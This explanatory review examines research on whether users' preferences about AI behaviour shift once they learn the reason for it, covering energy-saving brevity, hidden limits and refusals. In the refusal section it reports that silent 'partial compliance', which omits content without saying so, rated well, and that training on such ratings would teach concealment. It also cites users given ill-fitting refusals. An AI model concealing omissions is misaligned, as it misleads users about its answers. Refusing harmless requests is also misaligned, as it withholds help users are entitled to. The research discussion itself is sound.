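# Whether people's preferences about AI behaviour change when they learn the reason for it, and how to measure them before and after

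## What can change when people learn the reason for an AI system's behaviour?

The makers of AI assistants decide much of how their systems behave, including how long an answer runs, which requests the system turns down, and how much computing it spends on a problem. Users see the behaviour but often not the reason for it, so when a company or a researcher asks what they want from the system, they answer from what they have seen. Whether knowing the reason would change their answers is a question for survey research, behavioural economics and psychology as much as for the study of AI. The answer matters in practice because developers train and adjust their systems partly on what people say they like.

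A user might find an assistant's short answers curt and want more explanation. If somebody then tells her that the maker keeps answers short because generating text uses electricity, she may still want longer ones, or she may come to prefer the short ones.

The energy saving in this example is real. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, ran 12 language models on five collections of mostly factual questions. A language model produces its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the energy it uses depends largely on the reply's length. In 500 replies that the team marked up by hand, the core answer made up about 42% of the text. The rest was extra facts, explanation, pleasantries, repetition and irrelevant material. Adding the instruction "Only provide the minimal answer" shortened replies by about 60% on average and by up to 88%,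 and cut energy use by about 28% on average and by up to 58%. Asked how many metres there are in 29 centimetres, one model explained the conversion step by step by default but replied "0.29" when given the instruction.

The short replies scored better on the team's own quality measure, which counts overlap with a reference answer. But the reference answers were also brief, and nobody asked users whether they were satisfied. Users may well be satisfied with short replies to simple questions. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026), which measured how far 76 models overshoot when a few words would do, cites earlier research in which people preferred short answers to such questions. The user in the example is more likely to be asking for advice or for help with something she does not understand. The published savings are a poor guide for those requests, because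 Poddar and colleagues left out opinion questions and warn that compression works badly for long-form tasks.

### Three messages in one disclosure

A user's *stated preference* is what she says she wants, as distinct from what she chooses when the choice has consequences. The two can differ noticeably when people instruct an AI. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared preferences that people wrote out as prompts with preferences inferred from their choices. As few as two choices predicted as well as the written prompt, and participants often picked the less accurate of the two methods.

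A *hidden limit* is a restriction on the system's behaviour that nobody tells the user about while she is using it. *Disclosure* means telling her that the limit exists, what it is for, or that somebody had kept it from her. These messages are separate, but in practice users tend to receive them together.

Something close to this happened in April 2026 to users of Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on April 16 the company added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The line limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Broader testing then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days later. The company had added it to reduce wordiness, and its account does not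 mention energy. Still, a user who first heard of the limit from that account learned all at once that it had existed, what it was for, and that it had applied to her own sessions without her knowledge.

An explanation can contain several facts, and each may change a person's preference in a different direction. Suppose a user assumes that her assistant gives short answers because it has no more to say. Learning that its answers are limited in length may make her want longer ones. Learning that the limit saves energy can make her more willing to accept it, if she cares about saving energy. Learning that the maker did not disclose the limit may annoy her enough to reject it, even if she would have accepted it with a notice. If a researcher presents all three facts in one sentence and finds no change on average, the result cannot show whether people were indifferent or had strong reactions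 that cancelled out.

Anthropic's account also covers a change that the company explained at the time, in a message in the product. In March it lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", meaning how long the model works on a problem before answering, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. Users still complained that the assistant felt less intelligent, and told the company they would rather have the higher setting by default and turn it down for simple tasks. The company restored it on April 7. Until then, most users had stayed on the lower setting despite notices that they could change it, so the complaints alone would have been a poor guide to what most users did. Those who stayed may have accepted the trade or never got round to changing the setting, and they may not have been the same people who complained.

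### Beliefs, weight, trust and enjoyment

Suppose the user hears about the energy and says she now wants to keep the short answers. At least four things could have changed.

She may have changed her beliefs about what the behaviour does. Before, she thought brevity benefited nobody, and now she thinks it saves power. Borisov and colleagues estimate that a few tens of unneeded tokens waste about as much energy as an LED bulb uses in a few seconds, which is negligible for one reply and matters only across very many. If the disclosure mentions energy without giving a figure, she has to guess the amount, and two users who both say "keep it" may have guessed amounts that differ a thousandfold. Her beliefs about the behaviour's drawbacks can also change, for instance if she learns that a length limit made the assistant slightly worse at its job.

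The weight she gives to the purpose is separate from her knowledge of it, because a person can know a fact without thinking of it. In the standard theory of rational choice, new information changes what people want to *do* but not what they ultimately care about. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) offers a model in which preferences between outcomes can change too. At any moment a person attends to some set of properties, *M*, and ignores the others. She prefers option *x* to option *y* exactly when she ranks the properties in *M* that *x* has above the properties in *M* that *y* has. In the paper's example, a person choosing between cakes ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. If she thinks only about sweetness, she takes the sweet, unhealthy cake over the plain, healthy one. Once she also thinks about health, she takes the plain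 one, though her ranking of the properties has not changed.

A user who is thinking only about thoroughness will prefer a long answer to a short one. Once she is told that the short answer saves energy, her preference depends on whether she ranks thoroughness or saving energy higher. She may believe the reason and still want the long answer. She may also switch to the short answer without having learned anything, since she already knew that computers use electricity.

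A user's trust in the company that makes the AI can also change. In the energy example, the company says it shortens answers to save energy, but this also saves it money, since longer replies cost the operator more, as Borisov and colleagues point out. One user will believe the stated reason and think better of the company, while another will conclude that it is a cover for cutting costs. Either view will affect what they say about the company's other products and the other limits it sets, whatever they think of short answers.

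Finally, the reason may change how much she enjoys the behaviour itself. The clearest evidence comes from food and drink. *Try it, you'll like it* (2006) reports an experiment in which pub patrons compared ordinary beer with the same beer plus a few drops of balsamic vinegar. Some never learned of the vinegar, some learned before tasting, and some learned after tasting but before giving their preference. Only the people who knew beforehand liked the beer with vinegar significantly less. Knowing about the vinegar seems to have changed the taste itself, so learning about it after tasting was too late to have that effect. Favourable labels can make people like something more. In *Morally “loaded” labels in the built environment influence perceptions and social judgments*, participants rated a lamp's light more highly when the label called it environmentally friendly.

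If reading answers is like drinking beer, learning about the energy would not change how irritating the user found the short answers she had already read. Any improvement would be in her experience of the answers she reads next. A survey with its second question straight after the disclosure would miss it.

A user may choose to keep an AI system's short answers after learning the reason for them, yet still not like them. In *Who Needs Cream and Sugar When There Is Eco-Labeling?*, Sörqvist, Hedblom and colleagues (2013) gave people two cups of the same coffee, told them that one was "eco-friendly", and asked which they liked better. In one experiment, participants learned which cup was supposedly eco-friendly only after choosing, and the researchers decided at random whether to tell them they had picked that one or the ordinary one. Among people who scored high on sustainable shopping habits,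 those told they had picked the ordinary coffee still rated its taste higher but said they would pay more for the other. The premium was smaller than among similar people who believed they had picked the eco-friendly cup, so taste still mattered. This group had only 21 people, and they gave their prices on a questionnaire without buying anything, so the prices are stated preferences too. Even so, the same pattern would be expected from a user who still dislikes short answers but leaves them on, and a survey that asked only whether she likes them would record no change.

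### Answers made up on the spot

A user may not have a preference before she learns the reason for an AI system's behaviour. Few people have considered how many words of explanation they would give up to save a given amount of electricity, and someone asked for the first time has to work out an answer on the spot. Psychologists call preferences formed this way *constructed preferences*. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) argues that the evidence mostly supports the view that preferences don't exist until people are asked for them.

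In a study at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79, and both carried some chance of a loss. The gamblers chose the two about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the risky one. People pay more attention to the amounts of money when they set a price, and to the odds when they choose. Similarly, a user might rate short answers poorly on a scale but pick the short answer when she sees it beside a long one, even if she wasn't told the reason for the AI's behaviour in between.

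*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005) describes three studies in which some people could not tell whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people have conflicting views on political questions and answer from whatever ideas are on their minds at that moment. A disclosure about energy brings energy to mind, so the answer that follows may express a lasting view or one that lasts about as long as the reminder.

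A constructed answer still has some value, because it shows which considerations the person weighs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a study of the ratings that developers use to train language models, distinguishes it from a *non-attitude*, the reply of somebody who has no view and answers to be obliging. Philosophers use the term *informed preference* when they discuss whether a constructed answer deserves more authority once the person has the facts.

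Some people change their answers even when they get no new information and the wording stays the same. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, a few other questions apart. Averaged over 53 surveys, 23% gave a different answer the second time, whereas random answers would give 50%. Improving the wording of questions made no clear difference. Jenke and King conclude that much of this inconsistency is human randomness. Even people with a fairly firm leaning would change their answers this often. Someone who picks an option with probability *p* each time will give different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is about 23% when *p* = 0.87.

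Judgements of AI answers look no steadier. The study closest to the example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), had ten people compare the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Ten people is very few, but people in larger samples also change their answers more often on close calls. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people up to ten times over two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants departed from their usual answer roughly 10 to 18% of the time on controversial pairs, more often when the decision felt hard. They hardly ever did so on the easy pairs in the larger of the paper's two studies.

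Random wavering of this kind runs in both directions, so it mostly cancels out across a whole sample, but not if the researcher starts with the people who complained. If 100 users have just said they want longer answers, each with the 0.87 leaning, about 13 will say the next day that short answers are fine, whether or not they are told about energy. To know how many of those changes the disclosure caused, a study needs a *re-asked control group*, people who answer the same question twice and learn nothing in between.

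## Do people choose differently when told that a behaviour saves energy?

In the studies published so far, many people switched to a lower-energy option once they learned which one it was, but interest faded as the option became slower or worse. Almost all of this research concerns options that users can see and choose between, so it provides less evidence about limits that a company has already imposed, such as a cap on the length of answers.

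### A second vote on the same two answers

*The Generative Energy Arena (GEA)* (Arriaga, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the example of the short answers. People voted, learned about the models' energy use, and could then change their vote. They voted in an *arena*, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed language models and pick the better one. Each pair consisted of a large model and a smaller one from the same family, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Companies rarely publish how much energy their models use, but the team could assume that the larger model in a family uses more.

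If a user preferred the large model's answer, the site told them that the small model had used less energy and asked, "would you change your choice assuming a loss in quality?" Users who preferred the small model's answer or called a tie got no follow-up question. When the team wrote up the results, users had asked the arena 694 questions. On average, they changed 46% of their votes for large models, with a range of 41% to 52% across the four model families.

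Large and small models had won about equally often in the first round. After the energy question, the small ones held more than 75% of the votes, and Arriaga and colleagues concluded that larger models are mostly not worth it from the user's point of view. Part of that jump comes from the way they counted. They worked out the small model's final share with this formula:

W_S(E) = W_S + T + W_L × E_c

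W_S and W_L are the small and large models' shares of the first votes, T is the share of ties, and E_c is the fraction of large-model votes that users changed. In an invented example, each model wins 40% of the first votes, 20% are ties, and 46% of the large model's voters switch. The small model's share then becomes 40 + 20 + (40 × 0.46) = 78.4%.

| | First vote | After the energy question, by the formula | The same, with ties left as ties |
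|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 78.4% | 58.4% |
| Large model | 40% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Tie | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The small model gained 38.4 points, but 20 of them come from reassigned ties. Even if learning about energy use had changed nobody's mind, the formula would have raised it from 40% to 60%. It is reasonable to guess that users who called a tie would prefer the small model, since a person who finds two answers equally good has little reason to spend more energy on one of them. But the site never asked them, and some may not care about energy. If the ties are left as ties, the small model still has a clear lead in this example, and its gain is 18.4 points, which is the change people reported.

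Some of those 18.4 points may have nothing to do with energy. Only people who had voted for the large model were asked a second question, so changed votes could only help the small model. If 23% of the large model's voters in the example changed their answer for no particular reason, as in Jenke and King's surveys, the small model would gain 9.2 points, half of its gain from switching. If the small model's voters had also been asked a second question, the same rate of change would have moved 9.2 points back to the large model. The rate may be lower than in those surveys, because users still had both answers in front of them, or higher, if many of the first choices were close. The arena had no control group that was asked again without the energy information, so we can't tell how many votes would have changed anyway.

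The wording of the second question also adds some uncertainty. A user might read "Assuming a loss in quality" as a reminder that she had just judged the other answer to be worse, or as a hint that it had flaws she had missed. And "less energy" could mean 5% less or 95% less.

The votes also came from a narrow group. Arriaga and colleagues estimate that students on an online course about language models, run by the Technical University of Madrid, asked at least 83% of the questions. Each student had to try five set tasks, such as inventing a slogan or suggesting a recipe from a list of ingredients, and then five questions of their own. The arena recorded 295 answers to the set tasks, as many as 59 students would give by doing all five. Since the small models finished above 75%, the large ones must have won fewer than about 46% of the first votes, so the switching rates for all four families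 are based on at most about 320 answers. A student who had already seen the energy question a few times would have had energy in mind when casting her next "first" vote, and may have guessed what her teachers hoped to find.

Users of the arena also gave up nothing by switching their votes, since they had already read the answer they liked better. The 46% therefore measures only a stated preference.

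Other arenas could run a stronger version of this test. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's arena, where users vote and then see the names of the two models and an estimate of the environmental impact of the answers. If the platform showed the energy estimate to only a random half of users after they voted, then asked everyone to vote again, the difference between the halves would show how many votes the estimate had changed.

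### Picking a model by its energy label

People commit themselves a little more when they have to choose a model before using it. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 British employees chose between two chatbots with the same made-up name, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. A randomly chosen group also saw an energy label like the one on European fridges, graded from A to G. The five-star chatbot got an F and the three-star one a B.

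The share of people who chose the three-star chatbot rose about eightfold, from 4.7% without the label to 39.3% with it. Most people who saw the label still chose the five-star chatbot. Klesel and Messer report the change as a nearly 13-fold increase in the odds, meaning the number of people who chose the three-star chatbot divided by the number who didn't. Those odds rose from about 0.05 to about 0.65.

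Very few people without the label chose the three-star chatbot, because it was rated lower and, as far as they knew, had no advantage. A lower price or faster replies might have attracted as many people as the energy label did. The experiment shows that saving energy is reason enough for about a third of people to accept a lower rating in a ten-minute online task, but not how energy compares with the other reasons a company might give. Each person chose only once, so the evidence for a change is a difference between two groups.

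The label had more influence on people with strong environmental attitudes. But participants filled in the attitude questionnaire after the task, and picking the green option may have led some of them to describe themselves as greener than they would have beforehand.

Both chatbots in this experiment ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. Even so, among the people who saw the label, those who had chosen the efficient chatbot were less satisfied with it (a median rating of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people's lower expectations made their experience worse. The beer drinkers who knew about the vinegar before tasting the beer responded similarly.

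That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because people chose which chatbot to use. Someone who finds chatbots mediocre in general may see little point in using extra energy to get a five-star one, and would give low marks to whichever one she used. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by comparing only people who had seen the label, but those people had still chosen their own chatbot. Random assignment, which Sörqvist and colleagues used with coffee, would avoid the problem. Researchers could give everyone the same chatbot and tell a random half that it is the efficient one.

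If the placebo effect is real, it may come from the chatbot's star rating for performance rather than its energy label. In the coffee study, an eco-friendly label tended to improve people's opinion of the coffee, but here the greener chatbot also had a visibly lower performance rating. If both chatbots had five stars, an energy label might not reduce satisfaction and might even increase it. A company that tells users it keeps answers short to save energy could therefore give them the impression that they are getting a lower-performing version.

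Choosing the efficient model saves less energy if people then use it more. Klesel and Messer tested for this and found no significant difference in the number or length of prompts. But they calculated that their test on the number of prompts had only about a 5% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed, so the question remains open.

A label can both inform people about energy and draw their attention to it. *Evaluating Visual Nudges and User Trade-Offs for Sustainable Computing in AI Interfaces* (Starke, Dauth and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of drawing attention more or less alone. The 93 participants imagined using a chatbot and chose among options that differed in speed, quality and environmental impact. All of them could read what the impact was, and some also saw a picture of a plant, which was green and healthy for low impact, drooping for moderate and dead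 for high. The picture contained no new facts, yet people who saw it chose low-impact options 23.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the others. They accepted low-quality answers about twice as often but were no more willing to wait.

As in Dietrich and List's model, attention alone seems to have changed some choices. The effect was modest, however, and people in both groups were already taking energy into account. Only one of the nine combinations had a high impact, and it was also the fastest and had the best quality. Each question showed three combinations at random, so this one should have appeared in about a third of the questions. Anybody indifferent to energy would have chosen it every time it appeared, but participants passed it over roughly seven times in ten. However, the choices were hypothetical, and it is easier to give up imaginary speed and quality than real speed and quality.

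### Waiting for the greener answer

In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 people, mostly researchers, teachers and software developers. When the question mentioned no downside, 84.4% agreed that companies should optimise chatbots to use less energy. Support was lower for more specific proposals.

| Proposal | In favour | Unsure | Against or not interested |
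|---|---|---|---|
| An energy-efficient mode | 68.8% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Choosing an efficient model even if it performs worse | 39.0% | 29.9% | 31.2% |
| Paying to offset carbon emissions | 31.2% | 24.7% | 44.2% |
| Limits on use, based on energy impact | 29.9% | 37.7% | 32.5% |

The survey recorded no behaviour, so these figures don't show the familiar gap between attitudes and behaviour that Patkar and colleagues see in them. They show a difference between two stated preferences, only one of which mentions a drawback for the user. The two can be consistent, because a person may want the company to save energy at its own expense. Of the 24 people who wrote down suggestions, 11 proposed better infrastructure, such as running data centres on renewable power, which would not noticeably affect users. A company that asked only whether chatbots should use less energy, and not whether people would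 accept a worse chatbot to save energy, would badly overestimate support for shorter answers.

People also had very different amounts of energy in mind. One question asked how many ChatGPT prompts use as much energy as fully charging an iPhone. About 22% of respondents chose 20 prompts and about 21% chose 1,000, a fiftyfold difference. (The researchers put the true number at 30 to 40, which was not among the options.)

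In *When LLMs Slow Down* (Kim, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 89 computer science students experienced the delays that can come with saving energy, which is a harder test than reading about them in a survey. They used a working chatbot with a default mode and five "eco modes", which cut estimated carbon emissions with methods that also slow replies, such as processing many requests together on fewer chips. Each token took nearly twice as long as normal to appear in mode 1 and about ten times as long in mode 5. The slowest replies in the study took more than four minutes. The carbon savings were estimated with a model of the hardware.

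For each mode, the students said whether they preferred it to the default. About 45% preferred mode 1. The share fell with every slower mode, to under 5% for mode 5, even though the slower modes saved more carbon. Students with stronger environmental norms liked mode 1 more than their classmates did, but they didn't favour the slow modes either. About 65% of the students thought they were unlikely to use such a chatbot every day.

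The drop is too steep for any plausible quirk of the design to explain all of it, though a few quirks probably made it steeper. For instance, the prototype had no stop button, so students who had seen enough of a slow reply had to wait for the rest. The students were taking an ethics course, though, and may have felt some pressure to give the environmentally friendly answer. If so, the general public would be even less patient.

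The effect of the environmental reason is harder to judge. Students who gave more weight to the carbon savings had about four times the odds of preferring an eco mode, and Kim and colleagues infer that recognising the benefit encourages people to accept the mode. This reasoning is close to circular, because the survey asked how much the savings had affected each preference, and people who prefer an eco mode are likely to name the savings as their reason. A fairer test would give some people the same delays without mentioning the environment and measure how many fewer accept them.

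People can also save energy selectively, on the requests where doing so inconveniences them least. After their survey, Patkar and colleagues gave eleven people from their own networks a chatbot with three modes, each running a different model, and showed them estimates of the energy each reply used. Over five days of ordinary use, the participants sent 55.8% of their 278 prompts to the energy-efficient mode. Ten of the eleven said they chose it regularly when accuracy wasn't critical. They sent about a quarter of prompts to the most powerful mode, which accounted for nearly 89% of the estimated energy. The researchers calculated that the group used 47% less energy than if it had run every prompt on the most powerful model.

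This study's results can't be generalised, because its eleven participants were acquaintances of the researchers and answered questions about energy awareness every day. But it is the only one of these studies in which people made real choices over several days of their own work, and the pattern makes sense. The user in the running example might accept a one-line answer about metres and centimetres but object to one about her tenancy agreement. If a survey asks her only once whether short answers are acceptable "to save energy", her reply will depend on which of these she is thinking of.

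### Messages about AI and the environment

A company that tells users it set a limit to save energy also reminds them that AI consumes a lot of it. The largest experiment in this area suggests that such news can reduce people's interest in using AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive message about AI and the environment, a negative one, or none. The positive message was that AI could reduce energy use in buildings, and the negative one was that using AI in every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses.

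Participants then rated AI's impact on the environment from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The negative message lowered ratings by 29.4 points and the positive one raised them by 20.5. The messages had much less effect on how people expected their use of chatbots to change over the next six months. On a similar scale, the negative message lowered answers by 9.3 points, while the positive one made no measurable difference. Results were much the same whether the text credited a scientist or a journalist.

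So people's beliefs can change a good deal while their intentions change only a little, and intentions only roughly predict what people will do. The negative message also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. A user who learns that short answers save electricity might similarly decide that the company should buy cleaner power instead of shortening her answers.

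People who read any of the messages rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than people who read nothing. This minor result fits the idea that many people have no settled view on the subject. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that respondents may not previously have reconciled AI's energy use with the energy it could save.

Messages had even less effect in an Oregon State University experiment on "design friction" in image generation, meaning steps that slow the user down on purpose. According to the university's news release (Lundeberg (2026), *Design tweaks promote responsible AI use for environmental protection, research shows*), messages about AI's environmental effects made users trust the system more but tended not to change their intention to use AI responsibly. The release also reports that this intention grew stronger when users had to search for existing images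 and specify details of what they wanted before the system would make a new one. The full paper is *Pausing for Reflection* (2026).

That last result is a problem for any company that hopes to get users to accept a limit by explaining it. Users may think better of a company that is open about energy and still want exactly what they wanted before. If the company measured only trust, it would wrongly conclude that its explanation had persuaded them to accept the limit.

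### Limits that users did not choose

In all of these studies, people learned how much energy an option, or AI in general, uses. No participant first used a system with a hidden limit and then learned that the limit was meant to save energy. A brief search found no study of this kind.

The missing experiment could well produce different answers. In the Generative Energy Arena, users who heard about energy could still keep the large model's answer, whereas a company that caps length makes the choice for them. In Patkar and colleagues' survey, 68.8% liked the idea of an energy-efficient mode, which people could presumably switch on and off, but only 29.9% supported limits on use, although both proposals had the same purpose. Limiting how much people use a chatbot is harsher than limiting the length of its answers, so support for shorter answers might be higher. Still, the 46% who switched in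 the arena are not a good reason to expect the same share of dissatisfied users to accept shorter answers once they learn the reason for them.

Habit may have the opposite effect, because someone who has had short answers for months knows what they are like and may have learned to ask follow-up questions when she needs more. The students with the eco modes, by contrast, were judging an unfamiliar delay within a single session. Most users of Claude Code stayed on its lower effort setting even though they could change it, and people might still accept an energy-saving limit for the same reason after learning why it exists.

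A user who discovers a hidden limit may react to the concealment as well as the limit, and none of these experiments involved concealment. Starke and colleagues warn that if an eco-friendly option noticeably slows the system down without explanation, users may feel misled or frustrated and lose trust. They suggest a short line beside the option that gives both the benefit and the drawback, such as 30% less energy for one extra second of loading, but they did not test whether it helps.

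## Does giving a reason make a refusal or safety limit more acceptable?

Giving a reason makes a refusal somewhat more acceptable, but in the main experiment on the subject, a vague partial answer increased acceptance far more. Refusals are useful to study because users know the assistant is withholding something, and researchers can add or remove the reason without changing the limit itself.

### What people say they want to know

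In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts, which often contain an assistant's safety rules. About 68% definitely wanted some disclosure of these prompts, 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% wanted none.

Participants could choose more than one time for the disclosure. The most popular choices were at first use of the system (59.8%), when it was updated (54.6%) and on demand in the settings (54.6%). These percentages seem to leave out the 12 people who wanted no disclosure. If so, about 53% of the whole sample wanted disclosure at first use.

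Participants most often chose to see the full text of the system prompt (27.0% of choices), followed by a summary (22.8%). They tended to want the full text in the settings, where they would go looking for it, and a summary at the start of a new chat. Those who wanted only particular topics disclosed most often picked legal compliance and safety, or the quality of responses. One participant became curious about the system prompt when the AI refused an innocent request.

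The survey did not ask participants to give anything up for disclosure, much as Patkar and colleagues' most popular question about saving energy mentioned no drawback. Participants had also just read sample instructions and weighed their benefits and risks, so the subject was fresh in their minds. Still, nearly three quarters agreed that publishing system prompts could create security risks, and most of those who agreed must have wanted disclosure anyway.

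Wanting to know about a rule is different from accepting it. Of the seven kinds of instruction in the survey, participants were most comfortable with those on compliance and safety, but they were judging the rules in general. People may feel differently when a rule has just blocked their own request.

### A reason compared with a partial answer

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans each rate eight replies, for a total of 3,840. Each question looked harmless and came with an innocent or a harmful motive for the participant to imagine. For example, someone asking how vaccines work might be a medical student with an assignment or someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are dangerous.

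A language model had written five kinds of reply in advance. A direct refusal simply declined, and an explained refusal added why. A redirection declined but offered related, safer information. "Partial compliance" gave general information without the specifics and never mentioned that anything was missing. Full compliance answered the question. Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7, and the study's regression results imply these averages:

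| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.38 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Adding a reason to a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.77 points, while partial compliance raised it by 2.04. Zheng and colleagues report that partial compliance cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a direct refusal. This is true of the increase in frustration relative to a full answer, which was 2.85 points for a direct refusal and 1.11 for partial compliance. The overall frustration score was about a third lower.

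Giving a reason had its largest effect on transparency ratings, which rose by 1.53 points. Partial compliance was rated slightly more transparent still, although it was designed to look cooperative while leaving things out. Participants didn't know about this hidden limit, so their ratings show what people prefer before disclosure and may change once they learn of it.

A developer who trained a model on ratings like these would teach it to conceal its limits. Current training may discourage this. Zheng and colleagues also tested several reward models, which score a model's replies during training, and these often ranked partial compliance last.

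The choice of questions probably made partial compliance look better than it is. One question asked about the benefits of a balanced diet, and a general answer may be all that anybody wants. A general answer would be much less useful to someone who needs the right dose of a medicine.

The same questions put the explained refusals at a disadvantage, because there is hardly any good reason to refuse to discuss a balanced diet. The instructions for writing the replies gave the sample reason that "providing such information could potentially enable harmful activities". A reason that fitted the request might have achieved more than 0.77 points.

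Giving a reason raised satisfaction by about the same amount whether participants imagined an innocent motive (0.78 points) or a harmful one (0.74). The advantage of partial compliance over a flat refusal fell from 2.38 points with an innocent motive to 1.70 with a harmful one. But participants were role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how well they kept to their roles.

### Rare and frequent refusals

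Each participant in that experiment saw an explained refusal only once. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of more frequent refusals. They showed 599 people 18 general-knowledge questions with an AI system's replies. One group saw no refusals, while the others saw either two or four, with or without a reason. Half of the remaining replies were true and half were false.

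The system replied that it was unable to answer, and in the explained versions it added that it either couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. None of these refusals were about safety. People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, it raised satisfaction from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The two reasons worked equally well.

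Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot make up for frequent refusals. Repetition may also have played a part, because people who saw four explained refusals read each of the two stock phrases twice, and a reason that seemed thoughtful at first may sound automatic when repeated. Giving a different reason for each refusal might have worked better.

The reasons did not improve people's overall rating of the system, no matter how rare the refusals were. This may be because a gain of 0.68 points on two replies out of 18 raises average satisfaction by less than 0.08 points. The refusals made no significant difference to the overall rating either. A company that tested its explanations only by asking users how they liked the product would probably find no effect, even if the explanations had made refusals less annoying.

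Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. They did not know for certain which answers were false, and neither stated reason included the fact that the alternative to a refusal might be a made-up answer. That fact seems much more likely to change someone's preference than a remark about insufficient information.

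### Does it matter what the reason says?

A reason might help because people find it convincing, or merely because they hear one. Psychologists have tested this with *placebic* explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content. In the classic experiment (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*), an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a copying machine, giving no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The table shows how many people agreed.

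| Size of the favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but only the real reason helped when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues argued that people often respond to the familiar form of a request without thinking about its content, unless the request is inconvenient enough to make them pay attention.

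The famous result comes from small groups. Nine of 15 people agreed to the small favour without a reason and 14 of 15 agreed with an empty reason, a difference of five people. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports four further studies, three of them at copying machines, that did not reproduce the original pattern. People were less willing to give way to somebody who didn't want to wait than to somebody who felt sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason.

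*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with a program that recommended food, comparing real explanations, empty ones and none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. But only 30 people took part, divided among three groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

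Other experiments suggest that a bad explanation can be worse than none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, participants underestimated the accuracy of an image-recognition system when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people guessed, with advice from an AI, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer followed the advice when it came with a bogus explanation. Even genuine explanations may not help. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that adding them to a highly accurate system reduced people's trust in it.

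The effect of giving a reason also depends on whether people can compare replies. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people trusted a language model's replies about equally whatever explanation came with them. When they could compare several replies, they trusted the explained ones more, and false explanations lowered their trust in a reply. Zheng and colleagues' participants saw every kind of refusal within a few minutes, which may have made the reason stand out more than it would to a user whose assistant always explains its refusals.

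These computer experiments all concern advice that people are free to ignore. A refusal takes that choice away, so users may examine the reason for it more critically. A researcher could test how much the content of a reason matters by giving some people an empty one, such as "I can't answer that because I'm unable to". Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Nahar and colleagues did this. Nahar and colleagues' two reasons worked equally well, which may mean that the exact content matters little, but both were about a lack of good information.

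### Reasons that blame the user

Users can also feel judged by the reason for a refusal. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbot refusals affect people who use chatbots for mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the 53.

One man was chatting about how alcohol tired him more as he got older when the assistant replied that it was "not able to give medical advice". This reason did not fit what he had said, and he felt unsupported and watched. Another user felt shame the first time an assistant told her it couldn't talk about a subject.

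The interviewees wanted several things from a refusal besides a reason:

- an explanation of the system's limits before they came to rely on it, which one user compared to informed consent
- a question about what they meant before the assistant decided to refuse
- wording that did not blame them
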